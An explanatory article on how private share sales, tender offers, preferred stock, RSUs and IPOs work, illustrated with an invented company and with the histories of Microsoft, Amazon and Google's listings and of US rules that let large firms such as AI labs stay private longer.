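# Private funding of AI labs before their stock market listings, and how listings let early investors and employees sell

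## How private shares are sold and what happens to them in an IPO

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Until then, the company is private and raises money by selling shares to a limited group of investors, mostly funds. It often pays its staff partly in shares or promises of shares. Holders of private shares cannot sell them whenever they like. They have to wait for a liquidity event, such as an IPO or a purchase of the whole company, when they can exchange their shares for cash.

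By late 2026 the leading AI labs had each raised more than $100 billion in private money, and employees had sold billions of dollars of shares without a stock market listing. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI decided to wait until 2027. An IPO can raise money for the company and let existing shareholders sell their shares. The example below uses a small invented company, Quillmere, to show how to calculate how much an IPO does of each.

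### A funding round

Quillmere's two founders start with 8 million shares between them and set aside another 2 million for future staff, so the founders have 80% of the 10 million shares.

A year later, a venture capital fund offers to invest $10 million. In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price, based on a negotiated value for the business before the investment. Here the company and the fund agree on $40 million, the pre-money valuation. Dividing that by the 10 million existing shares gives $4 a share, so the fund's $10 million buys 2.5 million new shares. The post-money valuation is the share price times the total number of shares after the round, which is $4 times 12.5 million, or $50 million. The law firm Silicon Legal Strategy's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) adds the new funds to the pre-money valuation, which gives the same figure.

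The new shares are primary shares, meaning that the company sells them and keeps the money. The founders still own 8 million shares, but these now make up 64% of the company. This fall in their percentage is called dilution. It does not necessarily make them poorer, because the company now has $10 million more in the bank.

A valuation also depends on which shares are counted. Funding rounds usually use the "fully diluted" count, which Silicon Legal Strategy defines as including every share that options, warrants and convertible notes could create, plus the whole pool set aside for staff, even the part not yet granted. Without Quillmere's staff pool, the same $4 price would give a valuation of $42 million instead of $50 million.

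Two years later, Quillmere sells another 2.5 million new shares to a second fund at $20 each, raising $50 million. There are now 15 million shares, the post-money valuation is $300 million, and the founders' stake has fallen to 53.3%.

### A tender offer

A year after that, Quillmere has enough cash, but its early employees want money to buy houses. Some of them own shares they bought with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The company arranges a tender offer, an organised sale in which a private company's employees or investors may sell shares at a set price. Outside investors offer $24 a share for up to 500,000 shares. Staff sell 300,000 and the founders 200,000.

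The buyers pay $12 million, all of which goes to the sellers. Quillmere issues no new shares, so the total stays at 15 million, and the founders' stake falls to 52% only because they sold some of their shares. Shares sold this way are called secondary shares. A newspaper might well report that Quillmere is now "valued at $360 million" ($24 times 15 million), as it might after a funding round, but Quillmere has raised no money and has paid some legal fees.

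One of the buyers is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold shares in one company on behalf of several investors. Twelve people each put $200,000 into the SPV, which uses the $2.4 million to buy 100,000 Quillmere shares. Quillmere adds only the SPV to its list of shareholders, because the twelve investors own stakes in the SPV rather than shares in Quillmere. Investors in an SPV usually pay its organiser a fee.

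### Preferred and common stock

So far every share has counted the same, which is a simplification. Founders and staff hold common stock. The two funds bought preferred stock, the class private investors usually buy, and it comes with extra rights. The main one is the liquidation preference: if someone buys the company or it closes down, the preferred holders may take back a fixed sum, normally what they paid, before the common holders get anything. Alternatively they can convert their shares into common stock and take an equal part with everyone else. They choose whichever pays more. (Some preferred stock is "participating", and its holders can do both, up to a limit.)

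Suppose a buyer pays only $90 million for the whole of Quillmere. Split evenly over 15 million shares, that would be $6 each. The second fund would get $15 million for its 2.5 million shares, so it takes back its $50 million instead, leaving $40 million. The first fund could convert to common shares and receive $3.20 a share, or take back the $10 million it paid, which is $4 a share. It takes the $10 million. The holders of the 10 million common shares divide the remaining $30 million and get $3 a share, while the second fund gets back the full $20 a share it paid.

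A post-money valuation ignores the differences between share classes, because it prices every share as if it were the newest preferred share. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, the finance professors Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately at 135 American "unicorns" (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). The reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above. The value of a liquidation preference depends on how likely it is that the company will be sold for a low price. An investor who buys shortly before a successful IPO will probably never use the preference, so they have more reason to treat the post-money valuation as a market price.

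Preferred stock usually converts into common at an IPO, automatically and often one for one. Quillmere's staff would gain from this, because $60 million of claims that ranked ahead of theirs would disappear. But some preferred stock doesn't convert automatically if the IPO is priced below a set level or raises less than a set amount (Law360, 2022). Gornall and Strebulaev also found that some recent investors had obtained guarantees of a minimum return at the IPO. If Quillmere's second fund had a conversion threshold of $20 a share, and the bankers thought the public would pay only $15, the company would need that fund's consent to go ahead. The fund could ask for extra shares in exchange, which would reduce everyone else's stake.

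### Options, RSUs and the tax bill

Quillmere has used half of its 2 million staff shares for options. An early engineer received options to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each, the value of the common stock at the time according to an independent appraisal. American companies call this appraisal a 409A valuation, after a section of the tax code; Shearman & Sterling's *Glossary* has a short definition. If the shares reach $30, the engineer can pay $10,000 for stock worth $300,000. If they never rise above $1, the engineer can let the options lapse without losing any money.

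Options work less well once a company is valuable. At $15 each, the same 10,000 shares would cost a new employee $150,000. So Quillmere gives later recruits restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of free shares once certain conditions are met. At a listed company, the only condition is normally that the employee stays for some years. The employee owes income tax when the shares arrive and can sell some of them to pay it.

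Employees of a private company have no market on which to sell a few shares. *What Are Double-Vest RSUs* (2023), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, gives this as the reason for adding a second condition to the service requirement: a liquidity event has to take place before a set expiry date. The event is typically an IPO or a change in control of the company, according to another law firm, Cooley (2025). Until one happens, employees have no shares and owe no tax, however long they have worked there.

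The drawback of this arrangement is that employees owe all the tax at once. If an engineer with 20,000 RSUs has already met the service condition when Quillmere lists at $30 a share, the listing meets the remaining condition. The engineer then has $600,000 of income that day and, at an assumed tax rate of 40%, owes $240,000. Quillmere's staff hold 1 million RSUs in the same position, so together they have $30 million of income and owe $12 million, at a time when their agreements with the banks probably forbid them to sell.

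Goodwin (2023) lists several ways to pay the tax. An employee with enough cash can pay it directly. Or the company can "net settle", keeping 8,000 of the engineer's 20,000 shares, delivering 12,000, and sending $240,000 of its own money to the tax authorities. KPMG warns that this drains the company's cash at an IPO, and reports that companies often move afterwards to "sell to cover", in which some of the employee's shares are sold on the market to pay the tax. A company can also deliver the shares six months after listing, but the taxable income then depends on the price at that time. Goodwin notes that under any of these methods, the lower capital gains rate can apply only to a rise in value after delivery, so all the growth while the company was private counts as pay.

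If no liquidity event comes before the RSUs expire, the employee loses them. The company can waive the condition and deliver the shares, but the employee then faces the original problem of owing cash tax on shares that nobody can sell, which Goodwin's *Part III* (2023) calls a "dry" tax. A private company whose oldest RSUs are close to expiry therefore has a reason to list even if it doesn't need the money.

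### The IPO, step by step

Quillmere first sends a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it. At this stage, Quillmere can still drop the IPO without having shown its accounts to competitors. When Anthropic announced such a draft in June 2026, it did not give a price or number of shares, and wrote that the filing "gives us the option to go public".

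**The public prospectus.** A company must make its registration statement, Form S-1, public at least 15 days before it begins its formal presentations to investors. The main part is the prospectus, which covers the company's accounts, risks and ownership. The price may still be blank, as it was when Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026. The cover shows who is selling. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company offers new shares and "selling stockholders" offer existing ones, with a statement that Anthropic will receive nothing from the sale of the stockholders' shares. Quillmere's IPO also includes both kinds, with the company offering 3 million new shares and the first fund offering 1 million of its 2.5 million.

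**The price range.** The company then files an amended S-1 with a price range, in Quillmere's case $26 to $30 a share. The underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale, collect orders from large investors to learn how many shares they would buy at each price.

**Pricing.** On the evening before trading starts, the company and the banks fix one price, which can fall outside the range they proposed earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), Anthropic proposed $70 to $78 a share. It then sold at $83. Quillmere settles on $30. The underwriters buy the shares at a discount, 5% in Quillmere's case, and sell them to investors at the full price.

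The underwriters also have an option, called the greenshoe, to buy extra shares at the IPO price, usually up to 15% of the offering. It is named after the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, an early user. The banks sell investors 4.6 million Quillmere shares, but the company and the first fund supply only 4 million, so the banks are 600,000 short. If the price rises after the IPO, the banks use the option to buy the 600,000 shares from Quillmere, which earns another $18 million before fees. If the price drops below $30, they buy the shares on the exchange instead, which supports the price, and Quillmere issues no extra shares.

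**The first trade.** The next morning the exchange matches buy and sell orders, and Quillmere opens at $36. The banks use the greenshoe. Investors who bought shares at $30 have a paper gain of $6 a share, or $27.6 million in total. Quillmere receives none of that gain and no money from later trades on the exchange.

The float is the shares that can trade freely. Quillmere now has 18.2 million shares, which is the earlier 15 million plus 3.6 million new ones, less 400,000 that it kept back to pay the tax on RSUs. Its float is the 4.6 million shares in public hands, about a quarter of the total. In a very large IPO, the fraction can be far smaller. The shares sold in Anthropic's IPO came to about 8.4% of the company, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

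The other 13.6 million Quillmere shares stay off the market mainly because of a lock-up, a contract in which existing holders agree with the underwriters not to sell for a set time. That time is usually 180 days, according to the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings* page on lock-ups. The model text in Cooley's *Form S-1 Interactive Drafting Guide* also bars holders from lending the shares, pledging them or hedging against a fall in their price, and it lets the lead underwriter release any holder early. The parties choose the length, but the law requires the company to disclose the terms. The SEC tells investors to look up the expiry date because the price may drop in anticipation of the sales. Some technology companies now release shares in stages. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's schedule freed up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading.

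**Rule 144.** Securities law still applies after the lock-up ends. Every sale of shares in the United States must be registered with the SEC or qualify for an exemption, and shares from private sales are "restricted". Holders of restricted shares mostly rely on Rule 144, a safe harbor that lets sellers who meet its conditions sell without registering. The conditions depend on whether the seller is an "affiliate", roughly someone who helps control the company, such as a director or a founder who runs it.

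According to Cooley, a seller who is not an affiliate and has held the shares for a year can sell without further conditions. One who has held them for six months but less than a year has to wait until the company has been filing public reports for 90 days. Staff who received shares as pay can sell under a related exemption, Rule 701, starting 90 days after the prospectus. Most of Quillmere's investors have held their shares for more than a year, so the lock-up is the only restriction on when they can sell.

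Each affiliate is also limited in any three months to selling 1% of the shares outstanding or the average weekly trading volume of the previous four weeks, whichever is greater. For Quillmere, 1% is 182,000 shares. If 500,000 shares trade in a typical week, the limit is 500,000, and a founder with 3.9 million shares would need about two years to sell them all. The SEC may loosen the rule. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC’s 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to widen the safe harbor, planned for October 2026. The current conditions apply until the SEC adopts a final rule.

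**Preset trading plans.** Founders and executives nearly always know something the market does not, and trading on such knowledge is illegal. Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence if they trade under a written plan adopted when they had no important inside information. The plan must fix the amounts, prices and dates of the trades, or a formula for them. NASPP, an association for stock plan professionals, explains that the insider may not influence the trades afterwards.

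Directors and officers who adopt a Rule 10b5-1 trading plan must also wait before selling under it. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Amendments Regarding Rule 10b5-1 Insider Trading Plans* says the wait ends at the later of 90 days after adoption or two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. The rule caps the wait at 120 days. Suppose Quillmere lists on 16 November with a 180-day lock-up that ends on 15 May, and a founder adopts a plan on 10 February, just after the annual results. The 90 days end on 11 May, but the company files its next quarterly report on 12 May, so the wait lasts until 14 May, one day before the lock-up ends. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, and Dunshee (2026), writing for Cooley, points out that this could lengthen the wait.

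### Cash for the company, permission for the holders

Here is where the money went at each stage, before fees and tax:

| Event | Price per share | Shares afterwards | Cash to Quillmere | Cash to holders | Founders' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $4 | 12.5 million | $10 million | none | 64% |
| Second round | $20 | 15 million | $50 million | none | 53.3% |
| Tender offer | $24 | 15 million | none | $12 million | 52% |
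| IPO | $30 | 18.2 million | $108 million | $30 million | 42.9% |

On the day of the IPO, Quillmere gets $108 million for its new shares. After the underwriters' discount of $5.4 million and $12 million in tax on the RSUs, it has $90.6 million left. The first fund gets $28.5 million after the discount, for shares that cost it $4 million.

The remaining 13.6 million shares raise no cash in the IPO, but their owners gain permission to sell them on the exchange, some in six months and the founders more slowly. Until now, they could sell only when the company organised a sale. At the IPO price these shares are worth $408 million, about four and a half times what the company kept. The founders, who have a large say in whether and when Quillmere lists, hold $234 million of this. They could not collect that sum by selling everything at once, since the price would fall as they sold.

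A private round raises cash for the company without making it easier for existing shareholders to sell. A direct listing lets them sell because their shares start trading publicly, without an underwritten offering. In a basic direct listing, the company sells no shares itself and so raises no money.

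## Why technology companies listed, 1980 to 2004

Quillmere's owners gained far more from its IPO than the company raised, but a real board also has other reasons to consider. Finance textbooks usually give five reasons for listing. The company may need capital to grow. Founders, staff and early investors may want cash. Listed shares are also useful for buying other companies, because the target's owners can look up what the shares are worth and expect to be able to sell them. A listing brings publicity, which helps to win customers and recruits. Trading also gives the shares a market price, so employees no longer need an appraiser to value their options.

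A single IPO can do all of this, so it is hard to tell from outside why a company listed. Economists have tried to find out by modelling the owner's decision, comparing company accounts before and after the IPO, and asking finance chiefs.

### Listing as a step towards selling the company

In *Insider Ownership and the Decision to Go Public*, Zingales (1995) considers an owner who wants to get as much as possible for a company by selling rights to its profits and control of it. The owner gets the best price for the profit rights by selling them to many small shareholders, and the best price for control by bargaining directly with one buyer.

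For example, suppose a company's future profits are worth $100 million under its present owner. A rival could run the company better and make them worth $140 million. The rival would also get $20 million of benefits that other shareholders don't share, such as useful connections for its other businesses. If the owner sells the whole company to the rival and they split the $60 million gain equally, the owner gets $130 million.

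Now suppose the owner first sells 49% of the shares in an IPO. Investors who expect the rival to take over will pay 49% of $140 million, or $68.6 million, because they can hold their shares until the profits rise. The owner then bargains with the rival over the other 51%. That stake is worth $51 million to the owner and $91.4 million to the rival, so if they split the gain equally, the price is $71.2 million. The owner collects $139.8 million in total, nearly $10 million more than from a direct sale. The extra money comes from the rival, who can no longer bargain for a discount on the 49%.

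Listing makes sense for the owner in this example even though the company has no use for new capital. The result depends on investors foreseeing the takeover and on the law stopping the rival from taking profits that belong to the small shareholders.

In *Why Do Companies Go Public?*, Pagano, Panetta and Zingales (1998) used a large database of private Italian firms to compare companies that went public with companies that stayed private, both before and after the IPO. A later paper, *Why European firms go public?*, puts their sample at 69 firms.

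Larger companies were more likely to list. So were companies in industries with a high market-to-book ratio, which compares listed companies' market value with the value in their accounts. A high ratio may mean that an industry has many good projects, and its companies list to pay for them. Or it may mean that investors are overpaying, and owners list to take advantage.

The companies' behaviour after their IPOs counts against the first reading. The Italian companies seemed to use the IPO to repair their finances after a period of heavy investment and growth, rather than to pay for further growth. The money still went to the company, but it covered past spending. The companies also paid less for credit afterwards, and control of them changed hands more often, as one would expect if some owners list as a step towards selling. Few of these firms had much in common with a Californian start-up,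 so it would be risky to apply the findings directly to start-ups.

### What finance chiefs said

Brau and Fawcett (2006), in *Initial Public Offerings: An Analysis of Theory and Practice*, surveyed 336 US chief financial officers (CFOs). The top-ranked motive for going public was to make acquisitions easier. BYU (2006), their university, presented this as evidence against the theory that companies list to get the cheapest capital for growth. The CFOs said they timed IPOs by overall market conditions. They expected the IPO price to be too low and considered this fair compensation for investors' risk. Their main reason for staying private was to keep control of decisions and ownership.

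*Initial Public Offerings: CFO Perceptions* (Brau, Ryan and DeGraw, 2006), a second survey from the same year, had different results. The 438 finance chiefs surveyed said companies listed mainly to fund growth and to gain liquidity, meaning the ability to sell shares. Opinions were much the same before and after the dot-com bubble.

The two results may be closer than they look. A company that buys a competitor with new shares is both making an acquisition and funding its growth, so its answer depends heavily on which phrases the questionnaire offers. A more serious problem is that finance chiefs answer on behalf of the company. "We wanted to buy other businesses" is easier to write than "the founders wanted to sell", so surveys of this kind probably understate the founders' wish to sell, though it is hard to say by how much.

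### The 500-holder rule

American law gave growing private companies another reason to list. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with enough shareholders had to publish its accounts even if it had never sold shares to the public. Congress added the section in 1964 to cover companies whose shares were widely held but did not trade on an exchange.

By 2004 the rule worked as follows:

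1. On the last day of its financial year, a company checked its total assets and counted the holders of each class of its shares.
2. If it had more than $10 million in assets and 500 or more holders of one class, it had to register that class with the SEC. (The asset test had been lower in the 1980s. The limit of 500 was the same.)
3. It had 120 days to file the registration, on a document called Form 10, which asks for much of the same information as an IPO prospectus.
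4. After that it had to publish annual and quarterly reports, as a listed company does.

The count covered "holders of record", roughly the names on the company's own list of shareholders. A fund with hundreds of investors normally counted once, and so would the SPV that bought Quillmere shares for twelve people. Employees counted individually, and option holders counted too, as the journalist Battelle (2004) pointed out in *Google Filing Watch* when Google was approaching its deadline. A technology company that gave options to nearly everyone it hired could therefore reach 500 holders by hiring, without any new investors.

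A company could meet the rule's disclosure requirement without an IPO. According to the law professor Sjostrom (2011), the rule was never meant to push private companies into going public earlier, although it had that effect on Google. A company over the limit already has to pay for the reports and let competitors read them, which are two of the main drawbacks of being public, so it may as well have an IPO and get the benefits. The limit stayed at 500 until Congress raised it in 2012.

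### Microsoft, 1986

Microsoft let the *Fortune* writer Bro Uttal follow its IPO from the inside. *Inside The Deal That Made Bill Gates $350,000,000* (Uttal, 1986) describes a company that was reluctant to list. It had revenues of $172.5 million over the previous four quarters and pre-tax profits as high as 34% of revenue, so it could expand without outside money. Its only venture capitalist, David Marquardt, and his firm together held 6.2% of the stock. Bill Gates, the chairman, owned about half the company and worried that a listing would distract him and his staff.

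But Microsoft had been selling shares and granting options to attract managers and programmers. It estimated that more than 500 people would own shares by 1987, which would force it to register the stock. Uttal explains that registration would in effect have created a public market, but one with too little trading for people to buy and sell easily. Microsoft preferred to sell enough shares to create a proper market, and to do so before it had to register. Its president, Jon Shirley, said: "We decided to do it when we wanted to, not when we had to." Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter, agrees in a company history that the employee stock options were bringing Microsoft close to 500 holders, and writes that Gates would have preferred to stay private.

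In December 1985, Gates presented a plan for Microsoft to raise $30 million by selling 2 million new shares at about $15 each. Existing shareholders would sell about 600,000 more, and nobody was supposed to sell more than 10% of their holding. Including the underwriters' extra shares, the public would own almost 12% of the company, which Microsoft considered enough for a liquid market.

Gates also asked for a lower price than his bankers suggested. They proposed $17 to $20 a share, and he insisted on $16 to $19, partly because $20 would value Microsoft at more than half a billion dollars, which he thought uncomfortably high. A company short of cash would be unlikely to ask for less. He changed his mind in March, when orders were heavy and he realised that Goldman's clients would make an instant profit at the company's expense. The final price was $21.

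By then the company had persuaded two shareholders to sell 295,000 more shares to help meet demand. Microsoft and its selling shareholders received $61 million after the underwriters' fees, though Goldman Sachs credits the whole sum to Microsoft. Microsoft sold about 2.3 million shares, including the greenshoe, and the shareholders sold about 800,000, so the company received roughly $45 million and the shareholders roughly $16 million.

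Employees' wish to sell had influenced the preparations from early on. Frank Gaudette, the finance chief, favoured Goldman partly because he thought it would keep trading orderly as staff gradually sold their shares. Gates delayed the decision until he had consulted key employees, since some might leave once they could sell. From the listing, Shirley cleared more than $1 million and one programmer nearly $200,000. Gates received $1.6 million and kept a 45% stake worth $350 million.

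### Amazon, 1997

Amazon fits the textbook idea of an IPO as a way to pay for growth much better. When it listed in May 1997, it had been selling books online for less than two years. It had lost $5.8 million on sales of $15.7 million in 1996, and it warned investors in its prospectus to expect larger losses because it planned to spend heavily on marketing, staff and its website. Amazon had no profits to fund its growth, and growing slowly was not a realistic option because Barnes & Noble, the largest American bookseller, was opening its own online shop that spring.

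Amazon sold 3 million new shares at $18 and raised $54 million before fees. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, and the other existing shareholders sold none of their shares in the offering. Amazon planned to use the money for working capital, including expected losses, and for equipment.

The $54 million from Amazon's IPO didn't last long at the company's rate of growth, and the listing was probably more valuable for the funding that came later. In early 1999 Amazon borrowed $1.25 billion by selling convertible bonds, which lenders could exchange for Amazon shares. Such bonds are much easier to sell when the shares have a daily price. In August 1998 it also agreed to buy two internet companies, Junglee and PlanetAll, for about $280 million in its own stock, more than five times what the IPO had raised. Amazon had listed to fund its growth, but these purchases fit the acquisition motive from Brau and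 Fawcett's survey.

### Google, 2004

Google had more than 500 shareholders and well over $10 million in assets on 31 December 2003, as Sjostrom recounts. The law therefore required it to file a Form 10 within 120 days, by 29 April 2004. Google filed the form on that day, along with the registration statement for its IPO.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, explained the decision to list in a letter at the front of the company's first Form S-1 (April 2004). They wrote that the legal deadline for public reporting "accelerated our decision". They had also given employees a lot of stock and sold some to early investors, so "employee and investor liquidity were significant factors". Later in the letter, they described a larger cash balance as a source of flexibility and protection. They had always been open to staying private. The company soon generated its own cash, which removed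 "one important reason why many companies go public", and its investors were patient. New rules after recent corporate scandals had also made being a public company more demanding.

Before its IPO, Google withheld financial statements from employees who received stock options, according to the SEC's *Google, Inc. and David C. Drummond* (2005), an order that Google settled without admitting or denying the findings. Rule 701 let private companies pay staff in securities without registering them, but a company that granted more than $5 million of options in twelve months had to give the recipients detailed financial statements. Google feared that these would reach its competitors. It paused its grants in September 2002, then resumed them in 2003 without providing the statements, because its general counsel wrongly believed that other exemptions would apply. Google issued more than $80 million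 of options between 2002 and its IPO filing.

A fast-growing company that paid in stock therefore had trouble keeping its accounts private well before it reached 500 holders. Google could have stopped giving options to new staff, but that would have made hiring harder.

Google had little urgent need for the money from its listing. According to its *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), it had $549 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It planned to use the proceeds for general purposes, including working capital and possible acquisitions. It offered 14,142,135 new shares, a number that matches the first eight digits of the square root of 2, so it presumably did not base the number on how much it needed to spend.

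The Washington Times (2004) reported that Google's IPO priced at $85 a share, below the $108 to $135 the company had hoped for. At the lower price, Page and Brin sold half as many shares as planned, and still made $41.1 million and $40.9 million respectively. Under the final terms, which Google (2004) announced on 18 August, existing holders would sell 5,462,917 shares, or 28% of the offering. They would also supply the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy (the greenshoe), which would raise their portion to 37% if the underwriters used the whole option.

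Page and Brin said they encouraged shareholders to sell for reasons unrelated to wanting cash. A larger supply of shares would make the price more stable, they said, and shareholders' willingness to sell suggested that the price was not unfairly low. This reasoning may well be right, though it also served the sellers' interests.

The founders were much less willing to sell control. Google created two classes of stock, with one vote per share for the public and ten for existing holders. After the IPO, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6% of the votes, and all executives and directors together would have 61.4%, according to Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*. As in Zingales's theory, the founders sold part of their claim on the profits to small shareholders and kept control. There is no sign that they were preparing to sell control later, so only half of the theory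 fits Google.

### Were IPOs once about raising capital?

People often say that companies used to go public to raise money and now do it so that insiders can sell their shares. If that were right, the earliest of these three IPOs should have mainly raised money for the company, and the latest should have mainly let insiders sell.

| | Microsoft, 1986 | Amazon, 1997 | Google, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
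| IPO price | $21 | $18 | $85 |
| New shares sold by the company | 2.3 million | 3 million | 14.1 million |
| Existing shares sold by holders | 0.8 million | none | 5.5 million |
| Holders' part of the sale | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Company's proceeds before fees | $48 million | $54 million | $1.2 billion |

(The figures include the greenshoe for Microsoft but not for the others.)

Microsoft and Google listed 18 years apart, both because of the 500-holder rule. Both were profitable, had plenty of cash and had paid their staff in stock. Of the three companies, only Amazon, which listed between them, needed capital. A company's reason for listing seems to depend much more on how profitable it is at the time than on the decade.

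Insiders' wish for cash was already a familiar reason to list in the 1980s. Two of Microsoft's main competitors, Lotus and Ashton-Tate, listed in 1983. Uttal says Microsoft listed later partly because, unlike its competitors, it was not dominated by venture capitalists eager to take some of their gains.

Three famous companies are too few to show how common each motive was. *Do Firms Go Public to Raise Capital?* studies 16,958 IPOs in 38 countries between 1990 and 2003. New shares brought in 79% of the money raised. Companies that sold new shares tended to increase their investment more, repay more debt, build up more cash and return to the stock market for further funds. This is good evidence that many companies wanted capital, which seems to conflict with the Italian results. The difference may arise because the Italian study covers only one country and far fewer companies.

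The 79% still leaves out most of what insiders gain, because it counts only shares sold in the IPO. Gates sold less than 1% of his holding, and Page a little over 1%. Google's two big venture investors, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia Capital, sold nothing, so this kind of count would not include them as sellers. Each held 23.9 million shares, which they could start to sell when their lock-ups ended. At the IPO price, each stake was worth about $2 billion, more than Google raised in the IPO.

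## How large companies became able to stay private, 1996 to 2021

The 500-holder rule had put pressure on Microsoft and Google to list, and Amazon had needed the money. By the late 2010s, both pressures were much weaker. Congress had loosened the rules in 1996 and again in 2012, and large funds would put hundreds of millions of dollars into a single private company. Staff and early investors could also sometimes sell their shares without a listing, though usually only if the company allowed it.

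### The 1996 law

Before 1996, a private company selling shares to investors in several American states had to satisfy the securities regulator in each state as well as the SEC. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2019) gives the example of a Seattle start-up with investors in Washington, California, New York and Texas, which had to comply with four sets of "blue sky" laws, the state laws against securities fraud. Some states required only a form and a fee. In others, an official carried out a "merit review" and could block a sale that was not "fair, just and equitable", which is hard to judge when a company is young and its product is new. Listed companies were largely exempt from blue sky laws.

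The National Securities Markets Improvement Act (NSMIA), signed in October 1996, removed most of this burden by exempting share sales under the SEC's Rule 506 from the state laws. Rule 506 lets a company raise unlimited amounts privately from "accredited investors", meaning institutions and fairly rich people. An individual qualifies with an income above $200,000, or with more than $1 million in wealth besides their home.

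NSMIA also made it easier for venture capital and private equity funds to raise money. A fund with more than 100 investors used to have to register with the SEC, as mutual funds do, and regularly publish its holdings and their values. Venture funds avoid registering because these disclosures would reveal the finances of the companies they own. NSMIA removed the 100-investor limit for funds that accept only "qualified purchasers", who are individuals with at least $5 million in investments and institutions with at least $25 million. In 2017, only about 5% of venture funds had more than 100 investors, but those funds averaged $450 million, compared with $62 million for the others.

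### Did deregulation cause the fall in IPOs?

The number of American IPOs peaked in 1996, the year the law passed. Ewens and Farre-Mensa tested whether the law increased the supply of private money by comparing early and late funding rounds between 1994 and 1998. Young start-ups can usually find enough money near home, so easier access to investors in other states should mostly help older start-ups, which need more money. If the law worked, late rounds should have changed more than early rounds after October 1996.

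After NSMIA, the chance that a late round included an investor from another state rose by 4.1 percentage points relative to early rounds. The relative rise was 3.0 points in states that had already coordinated their blue sky laws, where start-ups had less to gain from NSMIA, and 11.4 points in the other states. Ewens and Farre-Mensa repeated the test for 1992 to 1996 and 1997 to 2001, when venture capital was growing just as fast but no comparable law took effect halfway through, and found no such change in either period.

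The evidence on round size is weaker. After the law, third rounds grew 30% more than first rounds. But late rounds also outgrew early ones in the 1997 to 2001 comparison, so the internet boom probably explains part of the increase. Funds that invested only in late-stage companies grew 47% more than those that invested only in early-stage ones. Foreign funds showed no similar pattern.

Private investment in start-ups at least four years past their first funding rose from $1.3 billion in 1995 to $33 billion in 2015. Companies could raise this money instead of going public. Among start-ups that raised at least $150 million within seven years of their first venture funding, 83% of those first funded by 1996 went public in that time, compared with 42% of those first funded later.

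None of this proves that the law caused the fall in IPOs, and the researchers became more cautious about that claim. In a 2018 draft, Ewens and Farre-Mensa called deregulation "a key driver of the decline in U.S. IPOs". In the 2019 text, they said explicitly that they had not shown that the law caused the decline, and in the version published in 2020, they described NSMIA as "one of a number of factors".

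Most of the fall in American IPOs came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so a popular rival explanation, the cost of being public, does not fit the timing well. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts 677 IPOs in 1996, 283 in 1998 and 80 in 2001 (*Initial Public Offerings: Technology Stock IPOs*, 2026). Congress passed the act after several corporate scandals to tighten the rules on accounting and internal controls, and other regulations followed. The extra costs may still help to explain why the number of IPOs stayed low afterwards, especially among small companies, since legal and audit bills do not shrink in proportion to revenue.

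Gao, Ritter and Zhu proposed instead in 2013 that a small company now gains more by selling itself to a large one, which can bring its product to market faster, than by staying independent. LexBlog, a legal blog network, summarises a related hypothesis, that companies now sell because they would not survive the competition alone. If either were right, acquisitions should have replaced IPOs. But Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that about 25% of venture-backed start-ups were acquired within seven years of their first funding, and that this share barely changed over the period. The share that went public fell from 26% of those first funded in 1994 to 2% of those first funded in 2000. Companies that stayed private made up most of the difference.

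This is fairly strong evidence against the acquisition theory, though it doesn't rule it out. The total could stay flat while more of the best companies sold themselves and fewer of the weak ones found a buyer. Comparing 1994 with 2000 also favors any theory of a lasting change, because companies funded in 1994 had the whole internet boom to list during, while those funded in 2000 soon faced the crash. But the IPO rate was still around 2% for companies first funded in 2009, long after the crash.

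Founders' growing control may also have helped companies stay private. Finance chiefs told Brau and Fawcett that keeping control was the main reason to stay private, while venture funds want a sale or a listing because they usually have to return money to their own investors after about ten years. Founders on average held about 50% of their company a year after its first funding in the early 1990s, and nearly 70% by 2015. Ewens and Farre-Mensa estimate that each extra percentage point of founder ownership lowers the chance of an IPO within seven years by 2.1 points. To separate cause from effect, they used differences in how much money local pension funds had available to invest in venture capital, which affected the terms founders could get. The method fails without California, which supplies 46% of the companies, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

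### How old technology companies are when they list

Ritter also records each technology company's age when it lists. The table covers selected years, with sales in 2024 dollars.

| Year | Technology listings | Median age | Median annual sales | Profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22 | 6.5 years | $64 million | 91% |
| 1986 | 77 | 6 years | $37 million | 74% |
| 1996 | 276 | 7 years | $33 million | 47% |
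| 1999 | 370 | 4 years | $23 million | 14% |
| 2004 | 61 | 8 years | $92 million | 44% |
| 2012 | 40 | 9.5 years | $154 million | 43% |
| 2019 | 38 | 11 years | $252 million | 29% |
| 2021 | 126 | 12 years | $234 million | 22% |
| 2025 | 34 | 12 years | $90 million | 24% |

Companies now wait about twice as long to list as they did in the 1980s, but the change came years after NSMIA passed in 1996. The median age at listing did not rise above 9 years until 2008, when it reached 14 (based on only six companies). Since then it has been at least 9 in every year except 2023, when only nine technology companies listed and the median was 6. NSMIA may have made it possible to stay private for longer, but companies evidently did not all do so at once. The rise began before the JOBS Act of 2012, so that law can't have started it.

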